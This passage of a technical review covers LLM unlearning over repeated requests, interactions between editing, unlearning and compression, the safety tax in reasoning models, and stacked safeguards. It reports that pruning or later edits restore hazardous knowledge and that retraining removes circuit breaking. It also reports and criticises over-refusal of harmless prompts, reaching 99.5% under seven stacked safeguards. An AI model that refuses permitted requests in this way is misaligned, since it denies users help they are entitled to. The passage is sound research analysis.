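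Utility drops most dramatically with IDK, from 0.562 to 0.248 at the second request and to 0.040 at the third. But utility is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever any one of its components is. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have very low utility even if it still knew most of the facts, because it would get almost no credit for its written answers. The deleted material shows some sign of this. After five requests, the model still correctly predicted 49% of the tokens in the deleted answers when it saw the tokens before them. A user who needs an answer still doesn't get one, but this loss may be easier to reverse than if the model had lost the facts.

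### Why later requests can cost more

Wuerkaixi and colleagues name two causes. The first is accumulative decline, in which each removal does some damage and the damage adds up. This would happen even if the requests were unrelated.

The second cause, cascading degradation, is an interaction between deletion requests. The requests often resemble each other, so removing the first batch of text also weakens the model's memory of the second. When the second request arrives, the developer still applies the full treatment, which is more than the partly forgotten text needs, and the excess damages other knowledge.

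They tested for this effect by using NPO with a retain term to remove five groups of fictitious authors from a model, one at a time. Just before each removal, they measured the probability the model assigned to that group's answers. These probabilities had already fallen well below their original values, so the model had partly forgotten each group before it was removed.

They then removed each group separately from the original model and compared the utility lost with the loss at the same step of the sequence. Because a harsher removal would be expected to reduce utility more, they tuned the learning rates until both versions reproduced about the same share of the deleted answers. The sequential removals still lost more utility, and the gap grew with each request. This is close to a direct measurement of interaction, and it includes the test of later requests alone that is missing from the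 table above.

The experiment is better evidence that later removals do more damage than of why they do. After four removals, a model has partly lost the fifth group, but it also differs from the original in many other ways, and some other kind of damage could also make it fragile. A further test does suggest that similarity between requests matters. When removals alternated between news articles and Harry Potter books, the first switch to a different kind of text did less harm than removing two Harry Potter books in a row. Removing the next batch of news articles then caused a sharp drop for the baseline methods.

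They also give a mathematical argument for a logistic model, which multiplies each input by the weights to get a raw score and turns the score into a probability. Two datasets have matching labels, and each example in one resembles an example in the other. The model either unlearns the second dataset directly or unlearns the first and then the second, with T steps of gradient ascent for each dataset. According to their proposition, unlearning the second dataset moves the raw scores on that dataset further in the second case, by at least T × C × √n, where n is the number of examples and C is a positive constant.

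Gradient ascent pushes hardest on examples the model has already begun to forget, because the push on each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If an earlier removal has lowered p from 0.9 to 0.5, the push rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

This shows that one removal can make the next more drastic. The proposition includes no legitimate tasks, so it does not show that utility falls. It also fixes the number of steps, whereas the experiment fixed the amount of forgetting. If a developer stopped once the second dataset reached a chosen level of forgetting, its scores would have to move less after the first removal, which would already have moved them part of the way. The proposition therefore cannot explain why sequential removal reduced utility more in the experiment. The experiment also used NPO, whose weight shrinks as an answer becomes less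 likely relative to its reference, so the result for gradient ascent does not automatically apply.

### Keeping later updates away from earlier deletions

Belieni and colleagues propose Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which restricts the direction of each update and leaves the unlearning method otherwise unchanged. A layer of a language model mostly multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W. If an update changes W by D, the layer's output changes by Dx. COP relies on the fact that the output for x stays the same when Dx = 0.

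After finishing a request, COP runs the deleted text through the model once more and records the inputs that reach each layer. It finds the main directions among them, at most 256 per layer in the principal experiments, and adds these to a stored set V. It can then discard the text itself. At the next request, the developer computes the usual gradient G, including the retain term, and replaces it with

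G(I − VV'),

where I is the identity matrix and V' is V with its rows and columns exchanged. The multiplication removes the part of the update that would act on the stored directions.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the text from the first request only ever produces the input (1, 0). The second request calls for a weight change of (0.3, 0.4). COP removes the first component and leaves (0, 0.4), so the output for (1, 0) does not change. But if some legitimate text produces the input (0, 1), its output changes by 0.4, as it would have without the projection.

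The paper's exact-persistence theorem extends this from one layer to the whole model. If an example's inputs at every layer lie within the stored directions when its request is complete, the model's output on that example remains identical after any number of later requests, however large their steps. The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer receives the same tokens as before and its update has no effect on them, so it passes the same result to the next layer, where the same reasoning applies.

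Three conditions have to hold:

- The projection must apply to the change that the optimizer finally makes. Common optimizers rescale the gradient and shrink the weights slightly, and either step can bring back a component that COP had removed.
- Training may change only weights of the kind described above. Other parameters, such as word embeddings, have to stay frozen.
- The stored directions must cover the example completely, which they may not do if the developer compresses them. A paraphrase of the deleted text may also fall outside them.

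Belieni and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments met none of these conditions fully, so the protection there was approximate.

Even if every condition held, the theorem would guarantee only that the model's answers about deleted material stay the same. Legitimate questions produce other inputs, and the theorem doesn't limit how much the model's answers to them can change. The projection can even hinder a repair, because it also removes the part of the retain term that acts on the stored directions. It should help utility indirectly, by preventing later requests from pushing further along directions in which the model has already forgotten enough, which should reduce unnecessary damage.

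In practice the projection seems to help a good deal. After five requests on the 1B model, utility with the projection was 0.461 for gradient ascent, 0.465 for IDK, 0.517 for SimNPO and 0.532 for NPO. Each method's total loss of utility was now less than five times its loss from the first request.

Some of this improvement may not come from the projection. The researchers tuned each version separately, and with IDK the two versions already differed after the first request (0.499 with COP, 0.562 without), when there was nothing yet to protect. The version with COP had also forgotten less by then, so its settings were probably gentler. Gradient ascent and SimNPO allow cleaner comparisons because their two versions scored almost the same after one request. SimNPO then ended at 0.517 with COP and 0.463 without, though the version with COP forgot slightly less.

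A second benchmark, RWKU, covers real, well-known people whom the model learned about in its main training. The researchers removed knowledge of 20 of them from a 3B model in five requests. With SimNPO alone, utility fell from 0.724 after the first request to 0.620 after the last, but with COP added it fell only from 0.726 to 0.720. NPO ended at about 0.60 with or without COP, though it forgot more thoroughly with COP. Most of these scores are higher than the untouched model's 0.497, because the retain term trains the model on the kind of questions in the test. The combined loss against the untouched model would therefore be negative, so only the comparison between versions is informative.

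These results come from one random seed, five requests in a single order, and models of up to 3B parameters. The researchers did not try to recover the deleted knowledge with further training. Each request also leaves fewer directions available for later ones. A layer with 2,048 inputs has 2,048 independent directions, so if each request protects another 256, none are left to change after the eighth. Storing fewer directions per request would delay this but weaken the protection. A new request can be hard to carry out even before then if its text resembles what the model has already deleted, because most of its update may lie in the protected directions.

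### The disagreement over ALKN

Wuerkaixi and colleagues designed ALKN to counter the two causes of damage they had identified. It starts from task vectors and sets a weaker training target for text that the model has partly forgotten. It also directs each request's updates toward weights that earlier requests didn't change, and lowers the learning rate on the weights they did change. Belieni and colleagues object that changing separate weights does not guarantee separate effects.

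The ALKN paper reports that the method retains over 95% of a model's utility after sufficient unlearning, but some of the paper's own results are lower. On Phi-1.5, a small and old model, utility on TOFU fell from 0.524 to 0.453 over five requests, which leaves about 86%. After removing three Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B, ALKN kept 66% of the score on knowledge related to the books and 73% on general text. The two versions of NPO in that test scored zero on both.

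Belieni and colleagues, however, found that utility fell sharply with repeated removal requests. On their 1B model, utility under ALKN fell from 0.599 to 0.534 after one request, 0.018 after three and 0.004 after five. On the 3B model, it fell from 0.667 to 0.040.

The two teams used different models, measured utility somewhat differently, and deleted different numbers of authors per request, four in one case and two in the other. How the settings were chosen may also matter. Belieni and colleagues tried 12 settings for ALKN on TOFU, over a range that included the original learning rate, and kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of utility and "forget quality". Forget quality is a p-value, often tiny, from a statistical test of whether the model resembles one that never saw the deleted authors. A model with a utility of 0.45 and a forget quality of 0.001 would score about 0.002, while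 a ruined model with a utility of 0.004 could score up to 0.008. The rule could therefore have selected a ruined version of ALKN over a useful one that forgot imperfectly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the team used a different rule on RWKU and utility under ALKN still fell from 0.497 to 0.156.

O3, another method for repeated requests, gave equally inconsistent results in the same study. It leaves the original weights unchanged and puts all deletions into a small add-on, which a detector activates when a question resembles deleted material. On TOFU with the 1B model, utility stayed at 0.576 after five requests, but the model still predicted 84% of the tokens in the deleted answers. On RWKU it forgot much more, but utility fell to 0.062. The original weights still contain the deleted material, so the model can draw on it to answer any question the detector misses, while a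 detector that reacts too readily worsens answers to legitimate questions.

### Hundreds of requests

Five requests are few for a service with many users. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested many more in *FIT to Forget*. In a run of 100 requests with gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on both deleted and retained material fell rapidly within the first 25. They then compared several methods over 300 requests, using synthetic personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. Their measure, retain utility, is 1 when the model scores the same on retained material as a comparison model that never saw the deleted texts, and it falls toward 0 as the scores diverge. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B and its final scores on the MMLU exam, where the comparison model scored 66.0.

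| Method | Retain utility after 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 | MMLU after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 61.2 |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 62.2 |
| O3 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.63 | not tested |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 65.6 |

ALKN declined here without collapsing, and it did even better on Qwen3-14B, where its retain utility was 0.71 after 300 requests. This evidence is useful for the disagreement because Xu and colleagues were presenting a rival method and had no stake in ALKN. It suggests that the collapse in the COP experiments is not typical of larger models, but it does not support a general claim of 95% either.

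FIT, the team's own method, first drops passages that repeat earlier requests, unless they contain something new that the model relies on. It then chooses a harsher or gentler unlearning method according to how sensitive the model is to the text, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that text. The researchers also tested FIT with each part removed in turn. After 300 requests, retain utility was 0.07 without the choice of method, 0.48 without the selection of layers, and 0.63 without the filter for repeated text. Removing the filter hurt utility least, which suggests that overlap between requests isn't the main cause of the damage, although the other two parts may already compensate for some of the overlap.

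The losses under FIT also level off. Retain utility fell by 0.17 between the 60th and the 120th request and then stayed between 0.70 and 0.72. By contrast, under gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B still had a retain utility of 0.68 after 60 requests but none after 180, so using a larger model only delayed the collapse. Neither method reduced utility at a constant rate per request.

The measured loss depends heavily on the choice of legitimate tasks. After 300 deletion requests, NPO without a retain term had lost 91% of its retain utility but only about 12% of its MMLU score. The retained material in this benchmark closely resembles the deleted material, while MMLU mostly does not. A developer who looked only at MMLU would conclude that hundreds of deletions had done fairly little damage.

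Utility can also recover as requests continue. When Xu and colleagues combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, retain utility on Llama-3-8B was 0.01 after 60 requests and 0.48 after 300. In the RWKU experiment, utility under gradient ascent was 0.004 after the fourth request and 0.366 after the fifth. Testing only at the end of the sequence would not have revealed that utility was near zero one request earlier.

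### Removing everything in one joint step

A developer could instead return to the original model at each request and remove all the material requested so far in a single step. Wuerkaixi and colleagues tried this and again matched the amount of forgetting. As the number of groups grew, utility declined mildly under joint removal and drastically under sequential removal. Since both models had forgotten the same groups about equally, the difference must come from whether the groups were removed together or one after another.

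The team considers joint removal unrealistic outside an experiment, because the developer would have to keep every text it had been asked to delete, as well as the original model, which still contains them all. The work would also grow with each request. Ren and colleagues are more hopeful about the growing work. They cite a study in which unlearning a random 5% of the material worked about as well as unlearning all of it, so a joint step might need only a sample. They also suggest recording deletions outside the weights, in a searchable store of what the model should withhold. Each new request would then only add an entry, but the knowledge would remain in the model.

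Joint training can also cause interference. Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, studied a model that had to forget the target, stay generally useful, keep answering questions on neighbouring topics, and resist attackers who write the opening words of its answer for it. The paper treats each goal as a "domain", so it does not test removing several subjects together. Simply adding up the training losses for the goals either severely reduced the model's general ability or left it with no real defence against the attack.

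To find out why, Zhong and colleagues compared the directions in which the goals pushed the weights of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was only 0.04 to 0.08. They attribute this to differences in format, since some of the training data consisted of long passages and some of short questions. After they rewrote all the data as questions and answers, the directions became strongly similar.

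COP keeps updates at right angles to the inputs of earlier deletions to avoid disturbing those deletions. Zhong and colleagues regard right angles between their goals as a fault, because their joint method is meant to make each goal help the others. In either case, changes at right angles can still interact, because the cross term in the second-order formula also depends on the curvature.

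## Combining different changes to the same model

A developer may make a model unlearn hazardous biology, correct some of its outdated facts, train it to refuse harmful requests, and then compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Researchers usually test each of these changes on a model without the others. When a developer applies them in sequence, a later change can add to the loss of utility from an earlier one. It can also undo an earlier restriction, and the model may then score higher on utility because the restriction has stopped working.

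### Editing, unlearning and compression

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of such changes, mostly on Llama-3 8B, a small and now old open-weight model. They used ten methods from three families and applied pairs of methods from different families in both orders. This gives only 66 ordered pairs, so most of the 417 combinations must repeat pairs at different compression strengths or on other models.

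Three of the methods edit knowledge, for example so that a model names COVID instead of swine flu as the latest pandemic in the United States. Fine-tuning trains the model on the new answers. LoRA does the same but trains only a small set of added weights. MEMIT changes the weights that seem to hold the facts. The researchers edited 50 facts at a time and measured edit success, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's answers match the intended ones.

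Three more methods make the model unlearn hazardous knowledge: gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain term), and RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activity whenever it processes hazardous text. The researchers checked the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. A model that guesses scores 25%, so successful unlearning should bring the score close to that.

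The other four methods compress the model. Wanda and SparseGPT prune it by setting some of its weights to zero, and GPTQ and AWQ quantize it by storing each weight in fewer bits.

Each combination in the study contains at most one capability restriction, since neither compression, which is meant to save memory and computing time, nor correcting a fact counts as one. The results are still relevant because developers compress nearly every model they deploy, and restricted models need the same maintenance as any other. The results show how a change that seems harmless alone can alter both the harm a restriction does and its intended effect.

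### Two measures of how changes combine

Kolbeinsson and colleagues propose two measures for a pair of changes A and B. Both start from a score between 0 and 1, such as edit success or accuracy on the MMLU exam:

order-free error = 1 − max(score with A first, score with B first)

order sensitivity = |score with A first − score with B first|

Order-free error is the gap between a perfect score and the pair's score in its better order. Order sensitivity is how much the score depends on the order. When the researchers vary a method's strength, they plot a curve for each order and measure areas instead of single differences.

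When the researchers edited the model with MEMIT and then pruned 25% of its weights with Wanda, edit success was 0.70, compared with 0.95 when they pruned first. The order-free error is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the order sensitivity is 0.25, or 0.24 when calculated from the unrounded scores. In the version marked as the conference paper, Kolbeinsson and colleagues say that order-free error uses the larger of the two scores, but their printed formula uses the smaller one, which would give 0.30 here. Their table lists 0.05, so the calculations follow the description.

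When the researchers applied gradient ascent, an unlearning method, and then edited with LoRA, edit success was 1.0, but in the opposite order it was zero. This pair therefore has the best possible order-free error, 0, and the worst possible order sensitivity, 1. A developer free to choose the order could keep every edit by unlearning first, but one who has to unlearn something after editing would lose them all.

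Neither measure is an interaction in the sense used so far, because neither compares the pair of changes with the unmodified model or with each change alone. The order-free error on MMLU also includes questions that the unmodified model got wrong. For RMU with MEMIT the error is 0.44, but the unmodified model's error is already 0.38, so the two changes together add only 0.06 in the better order.

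### Interactions in the published scores

Kolbeinsson and colleagues publish the scores needed to work out the interactions between changes. The unmodified model scored 62% on MMLU and 58% on WMDP. Applied alone, MEMIT and LoRA each lowered the MMLU score by 1 point, GPTQ at 4 bits by 2, RMU by 5 and gradient difference by 10. The table gives the combined loss for several pairs. Since the scores are rounded, an interaction of 1 or 2 points may not be real.

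| Changes, in the order applied | MMLU | WMDP | Combined loss on MMLU | Sum of individual losses | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, then RMU | 56 | 29 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| RMU, then MEMIT | 56 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| MEMIT, then gradient difference | 36 | 26 | 26 | 11 | +15 |
| Gradient difference, then MEMIT | 58 | 28 | 4 | 11 | −7 |
| LoRA, then gradient difference | 45 | 30 | 17 | 11 | +6 |
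| Gradient difference, then LoRA | 59 | 54 | 3 | 11 | −8 |
| RMU, then GPTQ | 53 | 27 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| GPTQ, then RMU | 58 | 45 | 4 | 7 | −3 |

The effects of RMU, an unlearning method, and MEMIT, a knowledge-editing method, add up in either order. If gradient difference replaces RMU, the combined effect is larger than the sum in one order and smaller in the other. Whether unlearning and editing interact may therefore depend on the method and the order.

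The low combined losses, however, occurred because the restriction had largely failed. With gradient difference followed by LoRA, the model lost only 3 points, but editing 50 unrelated facts restored nearly all of the hazardous knowledge, raising the WMDP score from 26% back to 54%. With GPTQ followed by RMU, the model also lost little, but the unlearning only brought WMDP down to 45%.

Some of the figures for gradient difference also look unstable. The MMLU score was 52% with the method alone, but 58% or 59% after a later edit by any of the three methods or after pruning a quarter of the weights. Quantizing to 8 bits, which did not lower the unmodified model's score, apparently reduced it to 35%. It is hard to see why pruning would raise the score when 8-bit quantization lowers it so much. The unlearning runs may have produced different results, although Kolbeinsson and colleagues report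 that repeated runs differed by only about half a point. The interactions of +15 and −7 are therefore weaker evidence than the steadier results for RMU.

Pruning can also restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. After unlearning with gradient difference, a model's WMDP score rose from 26% to 35% when Wanda was used to remove a quarter of the weights, and to 46% when it was used to remove 45%. A model pruned by 45% without any unlearning scored 50%, so the pruning had reversed most of the restriction. Removing 45% of the weights with SparseGPT instead left the score at 28%. A developer who tested the model only before pruning would have missed the problem, and one who found it afterwards would have to repeat the unlearning, risking a further loss of utility.

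### How much the order matters

The order in which changes are made often affects edits more than general ability. When a model was edited by fine-tuning and quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, edit success was 0.79 if editing came first and 0.44 if quantization did. When the same editing method was combined with Wanda pruning at 45% sparsity, edit success was 0.94 if pruning came first and 0.65 if editing did. The best order therefore depends on the methods.

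The result for MEMIT and Wanda, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues use as a prominent example, seems less secure. Pruning 25% of the weights after editing left an edit success of 0.70, but pruning 35% left 0.85, and at 35% the order hardly mattered. Order also made almost no difference for this pair on Mistral 7B or Yi 1.5 9B. Overall, the order effects for editing with compression varied between models, whereas those involving RMU stayed small.

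Changes to the same weights do not always interfere with each other. In the main experiments, RMU changed the third layer of the model and MEMIT the fourth to eighth, which might have explained why they combined well. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both methods acting on the same layers, and the order in which they were applied still made practically no difference. They conclude that the outcome depends on how precisely each method targets its own material.

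They also applied Wanda, RMU and MEMIT together, in all six orders. The individual losses on MMLU add up to 7 points, and the combined loss ranged from about 5.6 to 8.1 points depending on the order, so combining these three changes did not cause a collapse. But these were the methods that had combined best in pairs, and only RMU was a restriction.

Of the six orders tested on the instruction-tuned model, the version its developer had trained to follow users' requests, the one with the highest MMLU score (59.1%) also had the highest WMDP score (34.7%). The four orders with MMLU scores below 55% had WMDP scores between 26% and 28%. Much of the apparent benefit of a good order may therefore come from weaker unlearning. Wuerkaixi and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on repeated unlearning by comparing models that had forgotten roughly the same amount.

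The study's advice reflects this trade-off but does not fully resolve it. When only unlearning and compression are combined, Kolbeinsson and colleagues generally recommend unlearning first, because it is harder to make a compressed model forget. For all three changes, they recommend compressing, then unlearning, then editing, which favours the edits and general ability. A developer concerned mainly with hazardous knowledge might reasonably choose a different order.

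### Why a general exam misses the damage

In many of these combinations, the MMLU score hardly changed while something the developer cared about changed a lot. Reversing the order of fine-tuning and GPTQ changed the MMLU score by 1 point and edit success by 35 points. For MEMIT and Wanda, the MMLU score was 59% in both orders, despite the large difference in edit success. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks are a poor proxy for how well changes combine.

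A model can lose 50 recent factual corrections with almost no change in its MMLU score, partly because the exam covers dozens of subjects and has few questions, if any, about those facts. But if a hospital had corrected the model's information on 50 drug interactions, those corrections would belong on its list of legitimate tasks, so losing them would count towards L(S).

An MMLU score cannot show whether a restriction still works. A high score after two changes could mean that both did little harm or that the second undid the first. A developer needs at least one score for general ability, one for each earlier change that should survive, and one for each restriction that should still work.

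### Safety training after reasoning training

Developers cannot always choose the order in which they make changes to a model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they usually learn to do this in a separate stage of training. Safety training often follows, partly because reasoning training can weaken the refusals a model learned earlier.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on the open-weight Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples and compared two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they created, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought written by another reasoning model. The harmful score below is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully,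 and the reasoning score is the average of three mathematics and science tests.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the model's reasoning score by 22.6 points but more than tripled its harmful score. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax.

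The drop is large, but the experiment cannot show how much of it comes from an interaction between reasoning training and safety training. Measuring the interaction would require a fourth model, with the same safety training but no reasoning training. If DirectRefusal took almost nothing from the original Qwen model, most of the tax would come from the combination, whereas if it took 30 points from any model, the two stages would not interfere in any special way. Huang and colleagues did not include such a model in their main comparison, so the tax is the number of points one particular model lost when safety training was added.

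That cost varies with the model. With DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B lost 23 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Two other reasoning models also built on Qwen-32B-Instruct, LIMO-32B and a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, each lost about 15. With SafeChain, the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output lost only 1 point. LIMO-32B lost 8, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5, so it lost reasoning ability without becoming safer.

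### Cheaper safety training

Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did so little damage to the DeepSeek model because a DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled what the model would have written itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, turned this guess into a method. Before safety training, they have the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewritten part runs too long or turns into commentary on the task, they use the original. They then train the model in the usual way.

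They tested the idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, with three sets of safety examples. The first two columns of results give its average score on four reasoning tests, which was 57.8 before safety training. The last two give the average percentage of safe answers on three safety tests, up from 38.3% before safety training.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original examples | Safety, rewritten |
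|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting reduced the loss from DirectRefusal by about three quarters but also lowered safety by 3 points. The remaining losses of 9 to 16 points are substantial. In further experiments, reasoning ability fell as the researchers used more of the original examples and recovered as they replaced more of them with rewritten ones.

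This fits the explanation that unfamiliar text causes the damage, but rewriting may change more than the style. DirectRefusal teaches a model to think briefly in a fixed form, and a model that rewrites those examples may also make the thoughts longer and more varied. STAR-1 already contains careful reasoning, and rewriting it gained only 3.4 points. Part of the damage could therefore come from training on short thoughts rather than on unfamiliar text. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, so developers might reduce the damage by training less.

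Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training method as well as the data. They mix safety problems with mathematics, programming and general questions, and compute separate gradients for safety and reasoning. If the safety update would make reasoning worse, they remove the part responsible. Let gs be the gradient of the safety loss and gr the gradient of the reasoning loss. When their dot product gs·gr is negative, the corrected safety gradient is

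gs − (gs·gr / |gr|²) gr.

When the dot product is zero or positive, gs stays as it is. Suppose gr is (0, 1) and gs is (0.3, −0.4). Their dot product is −0.4, so the correction changes gs to (0.3, 0), which no longer works against reasoning. The COP method in the previous section also projects updates, but it protects earlier deletions instead of directly protecting a legitimate ability.

Sun and colleagues prove that the corrected update does no first-order harm to reasoning. The total loss then has an upper bound that depends on the curvature, the learning rates and the size of the updates. This bound is useful if training takes small steps, but it does not guarantee zero loss. For a model near the end of its reasoning training, the slope may already be close to zero, so the curvature that the correction ignores could be the main source of damage.

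Average ability hardly changed. On a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, the average over five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while the safety average rose from 44.0 to 92.8. The model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but small gains on three of the other tests partly offset this loss. On the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is far larger than most models in this literature, the MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

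The larger drawback is the increase in false refusals. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless requests on three tests designed to provoke such mistakes. After the new safety training, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training lowered the rate to 22.3%, with slightly lower safety scores. The safety results published alongside the good reasoning scores match those of the version trained without harmless requests, so the model that kept its reasoning ability was probably the one that refused 47.7%.

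Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. That is nearly true by their definition, which counts only lost reasoning ability, but users also lose out when a model refuses their harmless questions. The results suggest that developers can remove most of the loss on one kind of test while leaving a large loss on another.

### Filtered training data with later safeguards

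Data filtering has to come first because it determines what the model learns to begin with. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, leaving out texts on dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second model in the final phase of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

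Neither filter measurably lowered general ability, as tested by the non-biology part of MMLU and three tests of language and common sense. The researchers also took a model trained on the unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity when it detects the unwanted subject. Used alone, circuit breaking had only a minor effect on general ability. These results cover abilities unrelated to the removed subject, as does the usual definition of unlearning, so they are little evidence of how much less useful the model would be to a biology student.

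The researchers had good reason to combine the two safeguards. Filtering leaves gaps in what the model knows, but the model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves. Circuit breaking helps with this because it responds to the subject wherever the information comes from, but it is much easier to remove. When the researchers continued training on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, whereas the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on hazardous biology. No defence in the study withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the missing information in the prompt.

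For hazardous biology, then, the two safeguards block different ways of getting the same answer, and honest users may depend on both. Suppose a student asks how a common virus enters a cell. A model with filtered training data may not remember, but it can find the answer in a textbook chapter that the student supplies. A model with only circuit breaking may still answer from memory, provided the question does not wrongly trigger the safeguard. If the technical detail in the chapter triggers circuit breaking but the short question does not, the student can get an answer under either safeguard alone but not under both together. This could happen even though the two losses on general tests are minor. A useful test would give all four versions of the model (unrestricted, filtered, circuit-broken and both) the same legitimate biology questions, with and without a supporting document.

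## Stacking filters, guard models and safety prompts

Developers can also restrict a model without changing its weights, by adding layers around it. Testing each layer separately gives the exact number of refusals for the whole stack only if every layer just allows or blocks requests. Many real layers also add text to the request or change how the model answers it.

### The path of a request

*OR-Bench* (2024), a study of false refusals, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods to watch for them. In a heavily protected system, the question may have to get past an input filter, a safety prompt, the model's own training, a probe and an output classifier. Any of them can leave the shopkeeper without an answer.

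An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it. It may be a list of forbidden words, a statistical test for odd-looking text, or a guard model. It may block a question just because it mentions shoplifting. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) point out that models often respond to a risky request with a warning or a refusal, but a filter that checks only the prompt has to treat every risky request as if the answer would be harmful. When they added several such filters to LLaVA 1.6, an old model for images and text, it refused substantially more harmless prompts. They propose a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be harmful.

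A safety prompt's instructions make the model more cautious, so it may decline a question it would otherwise have answered, but the prompt cannot block anything itself. Even without such a prompt, refusal training may make the model refuse to help the shopkeeper.

A probe monitors the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score. If a question about preventing theft produces activations similar to those from a request for help with theft, the score may be high enough to flag the question as harmful.

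*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an output classifier that checks an answer while the model is still writing it, because the user sees the words as they are written. After every token, the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate exceeds a threshold. A single mistakenly high estimate can therefore cut off a harmless answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that reduces this risk by training a probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens.

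### Harmless prompts that look alarming

Researchers have built test sets of questions like the shopkeeper's. *XSTest* (2023) contains safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Several leading models of the time refused many of them. *XSTest* attributes this to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to certain words regardless of what the request means. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon on the grounds that the question was "not meaningful". Safety prompts changed how often models refused, but did not consistently make them safe without also causing false refusals.

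OR-Bench generates such prompts automatically and in much larger numbers. It counts a refusal as false if a safe and plausible answer exists. The benchmark JailbreakBench instead matches each harmful request with a harmless counterpart.

The prompts in these sets are chosen to lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, so a false-refusal rate of 20% on one set does not mean that a system refuses a fifth of ordinary requests. The sets are better suited to comparing systems, or comparing one system with and without an extra layer.

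### Seven safeguards on one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the most direct experiment on stacked safeguards. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, then sent it the 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench and 400 prompts from OR-Bench. They counted a false refusal whenever a filter blocked a prompt or the model declined to answer it.

| Safeguards in force | How the safeguard works | Matched prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
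|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | blocks text that the model finds very improbable | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | blocks text with unusual tokens | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | scores activations near the model's input | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | scores activations halfway through the model | 26% | 25% |
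| Guard model | classifies the prompt and the answer | 26% | 35% |
| Priming prompt | tells the model to be ready to refuse | 39% | 86% |
| At least one of the seven, each tested alone | | 60% | 90% |
| All seven together | | 83% | 99.5% |

The first two filters blocked no matched prompts, so their 8% refusal rate is the model's own. The full stack refused all 60 matched prompts that at least one safeguard had refused on its own, plus 23 that every safeguard had let through. It answered two of the 400 OR-Bench prompts.

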